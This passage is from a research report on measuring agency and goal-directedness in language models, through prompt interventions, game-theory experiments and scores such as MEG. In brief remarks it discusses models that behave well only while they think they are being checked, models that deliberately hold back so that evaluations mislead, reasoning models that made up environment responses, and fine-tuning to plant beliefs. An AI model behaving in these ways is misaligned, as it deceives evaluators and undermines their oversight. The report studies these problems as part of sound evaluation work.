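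| Coin at the end, harmless crate on the route: gets the coin | 95% | 61% |

The two networks get the same reward on levels with a moved coin. Network A almost always survives, finds the moved coin barely more often than it would by accident, and isn't affected by the crate. This is good evidence that its skills are intact and that its behaviour follows something other than the coin. Network B has trouble with the crate too, even though the crate gives it no reason to go anywhere else. An unfamiliar object in the middle of the level seems to disrupt it, so its failure with the moved coin is almost no evidence about its goal. The tester could try milder shifts, such as moving the coin a short distance from the wall, until she finds one that B can handle.

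Network A may still be following coins but recognising them only next to a wall. It would then run past a coin in the middle of a level, just like a network that only moves right. Behaviour on these levels can't distinguish the two explanations, but editing the network's internal activations might.

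## Changing what a language model is told about the effects of its actions

The picture on the screen was the CoinRun networks' only evidence that the coin had moved, and they did not respond to it. A language model's weights are also fixed, but it can read an explanation of what has changed. If an experimenter writes in the prompt that the ice now reverses most moves, a capable model can work out the better direction before it chooses. The experimenter can also leave the change out of the prompt and let the model discover it over repeated rounds of one conversation. Either way, the model can adapt to the new rule, as a mechanism intervention requires, without anyone having to train a new network.

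Changing the prompt takes much less computation than retraining. The seven training conditions of the mouse experiment become seven prompts. With 12 wordings of each prompt and 40 replies to each wording, the experimenter needs 3,360 short replies, whereas retraining with seven networks per condition would take 49 training runs. However, a new prompt changes both the rule and the words that describe it, and the model may be responding to either.

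### Four ways to change the consequences

| Intervention | What it changes | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in the prompt | The information in one conversation | A few replies per condition | The model doubts the statement, copies words from it or recalls a familiar answer |
| Repeated experience | The record of results in one conversation | Many rounds per conversation | Too few rounds, or a model that reads the record badly |
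| Fine-tuning on documents | The weights, to give the model new information | Thousands of documents and a training run for each change | The information doesn't take hold, or training damages other knowledge |
| Retraining on a different reward | The weights, by selecting different behaviour | Several training runs per condition | Large differences between seeds, or unfinished training |

Giving the finished model a statement or a series of rounds tests whether it adapts. Retraining it on a different reward tests the training process. Fine-tuning it on documents falls between the two, because it changes the weights but only to give the model information.

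A model learning from repeated experience needs enough rounds for the evidence to build up. Suppose a model plays the mouse game on the firmer floor and keeps going right. At first it assigns equal probability to the cheese being mostly on the right and mostly on the left. Each miss multiplies the odds in favour of the left by 7/3, and each success divides them by 7/3. Once misses outnumber successes by four, the odds are about 30 to 1. If the cheese is mostly on the left, reaching that point takes ten rounds on average, so still going right after three rounds doesn't show that a model can't adapt. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that models did well in repeated games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination. Whether a model improves over rounds may therefore depend on the kind of game.

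In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers continue a model's training on generated articles, textbook passages and similar texts that present a claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that the documents work best when they agree with one another and clearly reinforce the claim, and that realism matters much less. The method is useful for testing agency because the final prompt can be identical in every condition, so the model can't copy the answer from it. However, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used 10,000 documents and a separate training run for each fact, and the models became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

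Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid the separate runs by training one model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. With ten thousand training facts, the share of answers that treated a tagged fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%, measured on simple questions about facts the model had not trained on. When a user pushed back or a question assumed the opposite, the belief was weaker than in a model trained on a single fact. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and they expect beliefs to be harder to install in more capable models.

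The closest evidence on retraining with a different reward comes from *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model with 9 billion weights on two-player zero-sum games. The reward depended on how much the players could gain by switching strategies, which can be calculated from the payoffs without knowing the solution. The model trained on games with two or three options per player. On games with five options per player, its success rate, counting the best of four attempts, rose from 2% to an average of 37% across three training seeds, which gave 58%, 40% and 14%. A test of agency would require training under two opposed rewards and comparing the results, which Nie and colleagues did not do.

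### Games with stated payoffs

Researchers have also studied goal-directedness in language models with block-stacking puzzles, but games with stated payoffs suit this experiment better because the experimenter can write any payoff rule into the prompt and often calculate the best response exactly.

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The ranking of the four payoffs determines the game.

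| Game | Order of payoffs | What GPT-4 mostly did | Option with the largest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | defect | defect |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | defect | defect |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | cooperate | cooperate |
| Prisoner's Delight | R > T > S > P | cooperate | cooperate |

Defecting is always better for the individual in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating is always better in the Prisoner's Delight. In the other two games the best choice depends on what the other player does.

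Lorè and Heydari put each of four games in five contexts: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives, an environmental agreement between companies, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times per model, then measured how much worse a statistical prediction of the model's choice became without each game or context. This measure of importance averaged about 0.16 for a game and 0.05 for a context with GPT-4, 0.056 and 0.046 with LLaMa-2, and 0.0025 and 0.0082 with GPT-3.5. Context therefore mattered more than the game for GPT-3.5, although neither predicted its choices well. GPT-3.5 often defected even in the Prisoner's Delight.

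GPT-4 therefore responded to the payoffs, but the results in the table may have a simpler explanation than strategic reasoning, because a model that always chose the option containing the largest number would behave the same way. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Prisoner's Delight can't separate the two explanations, since the option that is always better also contains the largest payoff (or ties for it). A Stag Hunt can, if the prompt says how the other player will behave. Suppose R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the other player is a program that defects 90% of the time. Cooperating then earns 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and defecting earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. If the program instead cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating earns 4.5 and defecting earns 2.8. A model that weighs the consequences should defect in the first case and cooperate in the second, whereas one that looks for the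 largest number will cooperate in both.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) varied how long a game was likely to last. Language models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 against each other and ten hand-written strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. After each round, the match ended with a probability stated in the prompt. Each population had 24 players, and the more successful strategies multiplied over five phases. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

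| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The payoffs determine which of these changes should matter. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. If the match continues after each round with probability d and has no maximum length, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − d) and defecting throughout earns 5 + d/(1 − d), so cooperating is better when d is above one half. Raising the chance of ending from 10% to 25% only lowers d from 0.9 to 0.75, so GPT-4o mini's lack of response to that change is little evidence either way. At a 75% chance of ending, d is 0.25 and defecting is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its play accordingly, but GPT-4o mini did not.

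Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The mix of opponents also changed between phases, so the cooperation rates depend on which opponents remained as well as on the chance of a match ending after each round. When that chance is 75%, a match lasts 1.3 rounds on average, so most decisions are opening moves, and GPT-4o mini was eliminated after two phases. Still, the gap between cooperation rates of 2.2% and 95.7% is too large to attribute to these problems. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that varying the ending probability makes memorised knowledge less useful, but the models could also have memorised the standard idea that short games discourage cooperation. The researchers also told the models to maximise their total score, so the results measure how well each model pursued an assigned goal.

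Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so their rankings of models are out of date. Foster (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models in *Do Language Models Mix?* In the game, one player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. The choices match if they are Top and Left or Bottom and Right. Column earns more when they don't match. For a base prize u, Row earns ku for Top and Left, 2u for Bottom and Right, and u otherwise. Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8.

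In game theory's standard solution, an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching alone. In this game's equilibrium, Row chooses Top half the time whatever k is, because Column could profit by predicting any other mix. Column chooses Left with probability 1/k. But with written reasoning, all six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at k = 8. In an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios, 96% of people chose Top.

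This behaviour departs from equilibrium but is still evidence of adaptation. If Row expects Column to choose at random, Top earns (k + 1)u/2 on average and Bottom earns 1.5u, so the two are equal at k = 2 and Top is better at 4 and 8. The models behaved like a player who responds to her own prizes without considering how the opponent will react. An experimenter who accepted only equilibrium play as a sign of an agent would have missed this evidence. The rule of choosing the option with the largest number also predicts Top, so this game doesn't exclude it either.

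At k = 2, where the payoffs favour neither option, the three commercial models acting as Row chose whichever option the prompt listed first in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. This habit could be useful in the cutting tests, which depend on ties. It approximates the fixed tie-breaking rule that Assumption 3 requires, provided the experimenter lists the options in the same order in every condition. Changing the order between conditions would change the models' choices for reasons unrelated to consequences.

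Foster also found that a record of past choices can change a model's behaviour even when it contains no information about consequences. When the prompt listed the model's earlier choices and asked it to choose each of two options with probability one half, five of the six models alternated on 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. A test of repeated experience therefore needs a control conversation of the same length in which the results give no reason to change.

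### Separating the payoffs from the wording

To find out what a model is responding to, the experimenter can change the payoffs and the wording independently. Suppose she uses the payoffs of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Prisoner's Delight, and describes the players as either business partners or friends. The invented results below show the share of replies in which the model cooperates.

| Payoffs | Business partners | Friends |
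|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 20% | 70% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 85% | 95% |

The payoff change raises cooperation by 65 percentage points among business partners and by 25 among friends, an average of 45. The wording change raises it by 50 points under the first set of payoffs and by 10 under the second, an average of 30. Statisticians call the 40-point gap between the two payoff effects an interaction. An experimenter who ran only the 20% and 95% cells would see a rise of 75 points but couldn't tell how much of it each change caused.

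The interaction matters because a study that uses only one wording can miss a model's response to payoffs. When Lorè and Heydari described the players as friends, for example, GPT-4 cooperated whatever the payoffs. Its explanations emphasized the long-term relationship, although the prompt had ruled out later consequences. The word "friends" may therefore have changed which consequences the model took into account.

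For this reason it helps to use two kinds of wording change. The first only relabels the game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines a payoff-equivalent framing as one in which each new option corresponds to exactly one old option and every combination of choices gives the same payoffs as before. The second, such as making the players friends, keeps the stated payoffs but adds information that could reasonably matter. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), changes that only re-presented the same information shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, against 56 of 111 for changes to content or other parts of the design. Even so, swapping the order of two options, which only re-presents the information, lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in one model, Qwen3-14B. All 12 models were small enough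 to run on one consumer graphics card, so these rates may not hold for the strongest models.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number is another useful control, because it leaves the game unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that this substantially shifted cooperation in five commercial models. Foster multiplied the prizes by 10 and by 100 and found that no tenfold step moved any model's average by more than 4.4 points. The two studies used different games and models, so the experimenter should run this control rather than assume either result.

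With 300 replies in each of the four cells, the standard error is at most 2.9 points for an average effect and 5.8 points for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effects would take four times as many replies. But repeating a prompt is less informative than these figures suggest. Gemma 4, one of Foster's open models, gave the same answer in all 40 replies to 65 of 72 versions of a prompt. Such repeats give almost no information about other wordings, just as thousands of episodes from one network count as a single training seed. Foster used 12 versions of each game, with different option letters and orders, and treated the version as the unit when calculating uncertainty.

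### Doubt, memory and role-play

A model may not believe what its prompt says. In Sutradhar and Roger's tests, the original Qwen3-8B sometimes went along with a false fact in its prompt but almost always mentioned where the fact came from. They then rewarded their specially trained model for using such facts without mentioning the source. It mentioned the prompt less often, but they warn that it may have learned to leave out the source without believing the facts. For statements about a model's own situation, they measured only changes in behaviour and don't claim that the model believed the statements.

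A model's doubt about the prompt matters little in a made-up game, where the prompt sets the payoffs, but it matters more with real tools. If the prompt says that a familiar command for deleting files now copies them, a cautious model may still refuse to use it. An experimenter who controls the computer can make the statement true and let the model try the command on an unimportant file. If the model changes its behaviour only after the trial, it can adapt to the change but didn't trust the prompt.

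A model can also give the answer it remembers from a textbook. The model that Nie and colleagues tested solved well-known games perfectly, but before further training it solved only 34% of unnamed games with two options per player and 18% of those with three, even though approximate solutions counted. The simple rule of always picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad succeeded on 72% of the two-option games and 74% of the three-option games. The model's failures suggest that it relied on memory and calculated poorly when it had nothing to remember.

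A more direct test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the points. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, which made rejecting any offer below 40 the better choice. Of the 12 models, only R1-Distill, the one trained to reason, adjusted its threshold correctly. Qwen3-32B began rejecting offers of up to 30 but still accepted 33 and 37, close to the human pattern. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in all 540 games. Bin Tareaf gave every model the same series of offers because an average rejection rate would not distinguish a remembered threshold from a calculated one.

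In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), however, models played tic-tac-toe under unfamiliar rules that were equivalent to the usual ones. They played imperfectly but could often adapt, which suggests that they did not rely only on remembered positions. Memory is therefore one possible explanation to test in each experiment.

Bin Tareaf asked models separately whether they could name the experiment, and their answers did not predict how they behaved in it. Recognising a safety evaluation may matter more than recognising a game, because a model could behave well while it thinks someone is checking. Some models also act differently depending on what they are told about their own training. An experimenter should therefore repeat the payoff change inside an ordinary-looking task. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that adding explicit numerical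 payoffs to realistic scenarios nudged models towards self-interest. In 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs and no story, the models chose the equilibrium option, defection, about 91% of the time on average.

Finally, a model may be working out what a goal-seeking character would do. Describing the player as self-interested ended all cooperation in two of Bin Tareaf's models. A model that adapts its choices while playing such a character can still count as an agent, because the causal definition doesn't depend on where the goal came from. But the utility in the resulting diagram may belong to the character, and so may any rewards inferred from the model's outputs. To check, the experimenter can remove any instruction to maximise a score and vary the character. If the response to payoffs reverses whenever the character's aims do, the goal comes from the prompt. Foster's prompt described the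 earnings without telling the model to maximise them, so the model's response to prizes is somewhat better evidence of a default tendency.

### Telling only one player

With two models, the experimenter also has to decide which of them learn of the change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) calls an intervention visible to an agent if the agent has an opportunity to adapt its policy to it. Earlier work on causal games covered interventions that are visible to every agent or hidden from every agent, but an intervention can also be visible to only some of them. The paper proves that any mixture of these cases can be broken down into an ordered series of simple interventions, in which each agent chooses its policy after the changes it knows about and before the ones it doesn't.

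Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Alice and Bob, with payoffs in years of prison. If both cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. The game's designer then changes the rules so that both go free if they cooperate, but tells only Alice. Bob still believes the original payoffs apply, so he defects. Alice sees a game in which both could cooperate or both could defect, and if she treats the two options as equally good, she cooperates half the time. The expected total is then 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−4) = −4.5, which is worse than the −4 they get when both defect in the original game, even though the new rules are more generous.

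The designer could instead tell Alice about the change without making it. In a single round between two language models, Alice's prompt would be the same whether or not the designer made the change, so she would behave the same way and only the scores would differ.

Even under the new rule, cooperating never earns Alice more than defecting, so the example depends on a tie. An experimenter would get a clearer result by raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1. If Alice thinks Bob will cooperate with probability x, cooperating then earns x − 5(1 − x) and defecting earns −2(1 − x), so cooperating is better only when x is above 0.75.

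| Who knows of the new payoff | Alice's best choice | Bob's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | defect | defect |
| Both | cooperate if she expects Bob to, with probability above 0.75 | cooperate if he expects Alice to, with probability above 0.75 |
| Only Alice, who thinks Bob knows too | cooperate if she expects Bob to, with probability above 0.75 | defect |
| Only Alice, who knows that Bob doesn't | defect | defect |

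To run this experiment, the experimenter gives two copies of a model separate conversations, does not let them exchange messages, and changes only the sentences about the payoff and who knows it. In Foster's prompt, each participant is told that the other has the same information, which would be false in the last two conditions, so that sentence would need rewording there. If Alice cooperates when she thinks Bob knows the payoff but defects when she knows he doesn't, she is taking his likely response into account. If she cooperates in both cases, she may be responding only to the more attractive payoff in her own prompt.

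Over repeated rounds, the results can reveal a hidden change, but only if the players reach the outcome it affects. Two models that always defect would never receive the new payoff for mutual cooperation. The experimenter would have to make both cooperate for a few rounds, then leave them free to choose.

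## Scoring how goal-directed a system is

Algorithm 1 draws an arrow if a policy's behaviour differs at all between two conditions. This works for ideal agents with a fixed way of breaking ties, because their choices either change or stay the same. With a noisy network, the result can depend on how much data the experimenter collects. Suppose a language model chooses "right" in 52% of replies when the cheese is mostly on the right and in 48% when it is mostly on the left. With 100 replies per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the experimenter detects no response. With 10,000 replies per condition, the standard error is about 0.7 points, and the response is clear. Algorithm 1 then draws the same arrow for this model as for one that drops from 98% to 2%. A score for the size of the response would be near zero for the first model and near the maximum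 for the second, and more data would only make both scores more precise.

The algorithm's yes-or-no answer can also depend on how the modeller draws the causal diagram. MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that sees cheese on one side, moves, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. The algorithm finds an agent only if the modeller labels some of the variables as mechanisms, even though the causal structure is the same either way.

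*Math for AI safety* (2026) also treats agency as a matter of degree, and suggests using a system's time horizon as a stand-in measure until there is an agreed definition. The time horizon is the highest task difficulty at which the system still succeeds about half the time. Unlike the three scores below, it can be measured without first defining what a goal is.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare how well two kinds of description predict what a system did. A device description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". An agent description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system mostly picks the best action for reaching it. Either kind can describe anything, but one is often simpler. For a falling stone, Newton's laws are simpler than a desire to reach the ground, and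 for a thermostat the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than one of all its weights.

The comparison starts by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed actions, averaged over all of them, and D is the same average for the device descriptions.

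For example, suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on. The cheese is on each side in five of ten rounds, and the mouse goes to it every time. If the only candidate goal is cheese, the agent description has one unknown, the mouse's error rate. Averaging over every error rate from 0 to 1 gives the ten moves a probability of 1/11. A device description has two unknowns, how often the mouse goes left when the cheese is on the left and how often it goes left when the cheese is on the right. Averaging over both gives the moves a probability of 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that the mouse is an agent is (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 0.77, and after 100 such rounds it is 0.96.

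If the cheese is always on the right, the device description also has only one unknown. Both descriptions then give ten moves to the right a probability of 1/11, and the answer stays at 0.5 however long the observer watches. This is correct, because the clockwork toy would make the same moves.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on paths through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the balloons were possible goals. The devices reacted only to the cell in front of them and their own last move. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

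| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, with probability 0.92 |

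The third row gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. In the last row neither description predicts well, so the 0.92 means only that one predicts better than the other.

A sixth path went towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description scored 64.49 and an agent with a single goal scored 92.14, so the system was classified as a device, which had the lower score. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description scored 30.30 and the system was classified as an agent. They accept that the result depends on which descriptions the observer considers and how much weight she gives each one, and they call the probability subjective for this reason.

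Weighting descriptions by length creates a problem, because a device description can contain a planning program with a goal written into it. Any agent can then be described as a device with only a small, fixed increase in length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. Applying the method to a language model would be much harder than applying it to four balloons, because the observer would have to list the possible goals and work out the best behaviour for each.

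### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better someone can predict a system's actions by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a utility function U and a policy π, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | what the system observes) − ln(1/n_D) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, and n_D is the number of options at each one. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows its actual policy. The set Π_U contains the policies of hypothetical agents that pursue U at every level of skill. For each achievable average utility, it includes the most random policy that achieves it, so that predictions rely on no assumption beyond that level of success. The score uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best.

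For a single decision, the policies in Π_U have the form

π′(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′)),

where U(d) is the expected utility of option d, the sum covers all the options, and β measures how reliably the imagined pursuer picks the better one. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best option.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. The average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

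| Chance of going to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The score can be read as the average evidence per round that a mouse follows the best-fitting policy rather than a random one. For the 80% mouse, each round adds an average of 0.19 to the log odds, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 24 rounds, compared with seven for the perfect mouse. The maximum score is the sum of ln n_D over all decisions, so longer tasks allow higher scores. A task with twenty moves in four directions has a maximum of 27.7. Raw scores from tasks of different sizes therefore aren't directly comparable.

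Multiplying all the utilities by two, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. Doubling the mouse's utilities halves the best β, which gives the same predicted policy and the same score of 0.19. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, often uses a similar formula with β fixed at 1. With that formula, doubling the utilities would raise the perfect mouse's average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behaviour had not changed.

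The utilities can also be multiplied by a negative number, so a mouse that avoids cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because neither mouse's result is likely to be an accident. They mention that the score could instead be given a minus sign when the system does worse than random.

That choice matters for the mouse on ice and the clockwork toy. Both score 0.69 when the cheese is mostly on the right. When the cheese moves to the left, the mouse switches direction and still scores 0.69. The toy keeps rolling right, which is now the worst policy for getting cheese, but it also scores 0.69. With the minus sign it would score −0.69. Requiring a single β for both conditions also solves the problem. The toy's best β is then zero, because any nonzero β that predicts its moves in one condition mispredicts them in the other. The toy therefore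 scores zero, while the mouse still scores 0.69 per episode.

### When nobody knows the goal

A tester often has no precise hypothesis about the goal. She may suspect that a content recommender influences its users but not know in which direction. In the unknown-utility version of MEG, she chooses a set of possible utility functions and takes the highest score among them. If she chooses every utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three to consider (liking cheese, disliking it and not caring), because rescaling makes no difference.

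The highest score doesn't necessarily identify the system's ultimate goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables blocks every path from the decisions to a later outcome, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the outcome. In the icy world, the mouse's choice affects the cheese only through the mouse's position, so the mouse scores at least as high for its position as for the cheese. Unlike this score, the outcome cut in the discovery algorithm can separate the two. A tester can also use the theorem to look for a goal far in the future by scoring nearer events that lead to it.

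### Longer tasks and the cliff experiments

When a system makes several decisions in a row, the value of an action includes what the system can achieve afterwards. Soft value iteration works backwards from the last step, where an action's value is just its expected utility. At each earlier step t, the value is

Q_t(d) = E [ U_t + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β × Q_(t+1)(d′)) ].

The second term represents the value of continuing. If the next step offers two actions worth 1 and 0, this term equals 1.31 at β = 1 and almost exactly 1 at β = 10. As β grows, it approaches the value of the best next action, as in ordinary planning. The predicted policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q_t(d)).

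To find the best β, the algorithm compares the system's average utility with that of the predicted policy. It raises β if the system's average is higher, lowers β if it is lower, and repeats. This finds the best value because the fit has a single peak as β varies. If the utility function is unknown, the tester can represent it with a neural network and adjust the network's weights at the same time as β. The search may then stop at a utility function that isn't the best one, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

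MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a 4 × 10 grid. The system starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping on a cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They first scored policies that depart from the best action a fraction ε of the time. With the true reward as the utility, the score was 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 0.20 at ε = 0.5 and close to zero beyond that. With an unknown utility, it was 26.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.9 at ε = 0.5 and also close to zero beyond that.

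In the second experiment they scored optimal policies while making the task easier, by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An optimal policy for a larger goal gets a lower goal-directedness score for the true reward because more policies can do well by chance, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is deliberately pursuing the goal. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the full goal does. In the first row, the unknown-utility score is below the true-reward score. If the utility network could represent the true reward, as seems likely for so small a grid, its search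 did not find the highest-scoring utility function.

The score for the true reward falls steeply, from 37.8 for the optimal policy to 2.4 for one that departs from it 10% of the time. This is probably because the formula assumes that a system pursuing a reward makes mistakes mainly where they lose little of it, whereas these policies make them just as often beside the cliff. A trained network may make mistakes in yet another pattern, so it could score low because the formula models its errors wrongly.

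These were preliminary experiments on a laptop. MacDermott and colleagues think their method could scale to deep networks, because a deep network can serve as the utility function, but they warn that the computation may be intractable in large environments. Estimating the Q values from samples would give only an approximate lower bound. The tester also has to be able to run different policies in the environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if a different first step leads one of them to another part of the environment.

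Choosing the variables is also difficult with language models. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, because one of the functions rewards exactly what the policy does. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal very little. A tester would have to choose outcomes in the world, such as whether a program works, and be able to simulate how they depend on the text.

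### Separating effort from ability

Suppose two mice both reach the cheese 80% of the time. One always follows the smell, which leads to the cheese only 80% of the time. The other always knows where the cheese is but ignores it in some rounds. Measured against the cheese's true location, both have a MEG of 0.19. If the tester includes the smell in her model, the first mouse's score rises to 0.69, because it does the best it can with what it smells. To include the smell, though, she has to know what the mouse perceives.

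Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures mix goal-directedness with capability. Their own score is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

R_actual is the system's average result, R_random is the average result of random actions, and R_able is the result the system would achieve if it fully used its abilities. The mouse with the weak nose scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. The mouse that ignores the cheese could have reached it every time, so it scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score above 1 means the tester underestimated the system's ability, and a negative score means the system did worse than random actions would.

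To estimate R_able, Everitt and colleagues built tasks that split into parts. In their Blocksworld environment, a language model handles three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. For a 7.5 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.75 cm and the average of nine by 0.25 cm.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
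|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers despite random changes to its actions and irrelevant text from Wikipedia | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
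| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

For the first task, each model estimated the height of a single block, and its errors were recorded. A simulation then took the blocks from a real run, added one of those errors to each block's true height, chose the two blocks that looked tallest and recorded their tower's true height. R_able is the average over 10,000 simulations, and R_random comes from choosing pairs of blocks at random.

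A model can therefore fail a task and still score close to 1. Suppose there are four blocks and the pass mark is an average tower of 16.5 cm. Random pairs average 15 cm and the tallest pairs average 17 cm. Model A is bad at interpreting its measurements, so the simulation predicts 16 cm. Its actual towers average 15.95 cm. It fails, but its score is 0.95 / 1 = 0.95. Model B also averages 15.95 cm, but it estimates single heights well enough for the simulation to predict 16.9 cm. Its score is 0.95 / 1.9 = 0.5.

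In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash. They ran each model with 30 random seeds on every task and subtask, for each number of blocks. They left out models trained to reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's responses. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the results are better evidence of how the score behaves than of what current systems do.

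Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and on some tasks their scores were too close to 1 to be sure that they fell short of full use. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but these two scored very high on it. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others on the whole task, which lowered their scores.

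To test whether the longer conversation in a full task explains the drop in performance, Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models still generally did better than on the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results in the information-gathering task, but they remained far below its estimated ability. The models' ranking was roughly the same in all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures a stable property of the models.

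The weakest assumption is that a model does its best in the subtasks. If model B were also careless when estimating a single height, the simulation might predict 16 cm, and model B's score would rise from 0.5 to 0.95. A model that held back everywhere would look fully goal-directed. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have taught the models to keep their outputs short and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those goals instead.

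### Tests on newer models

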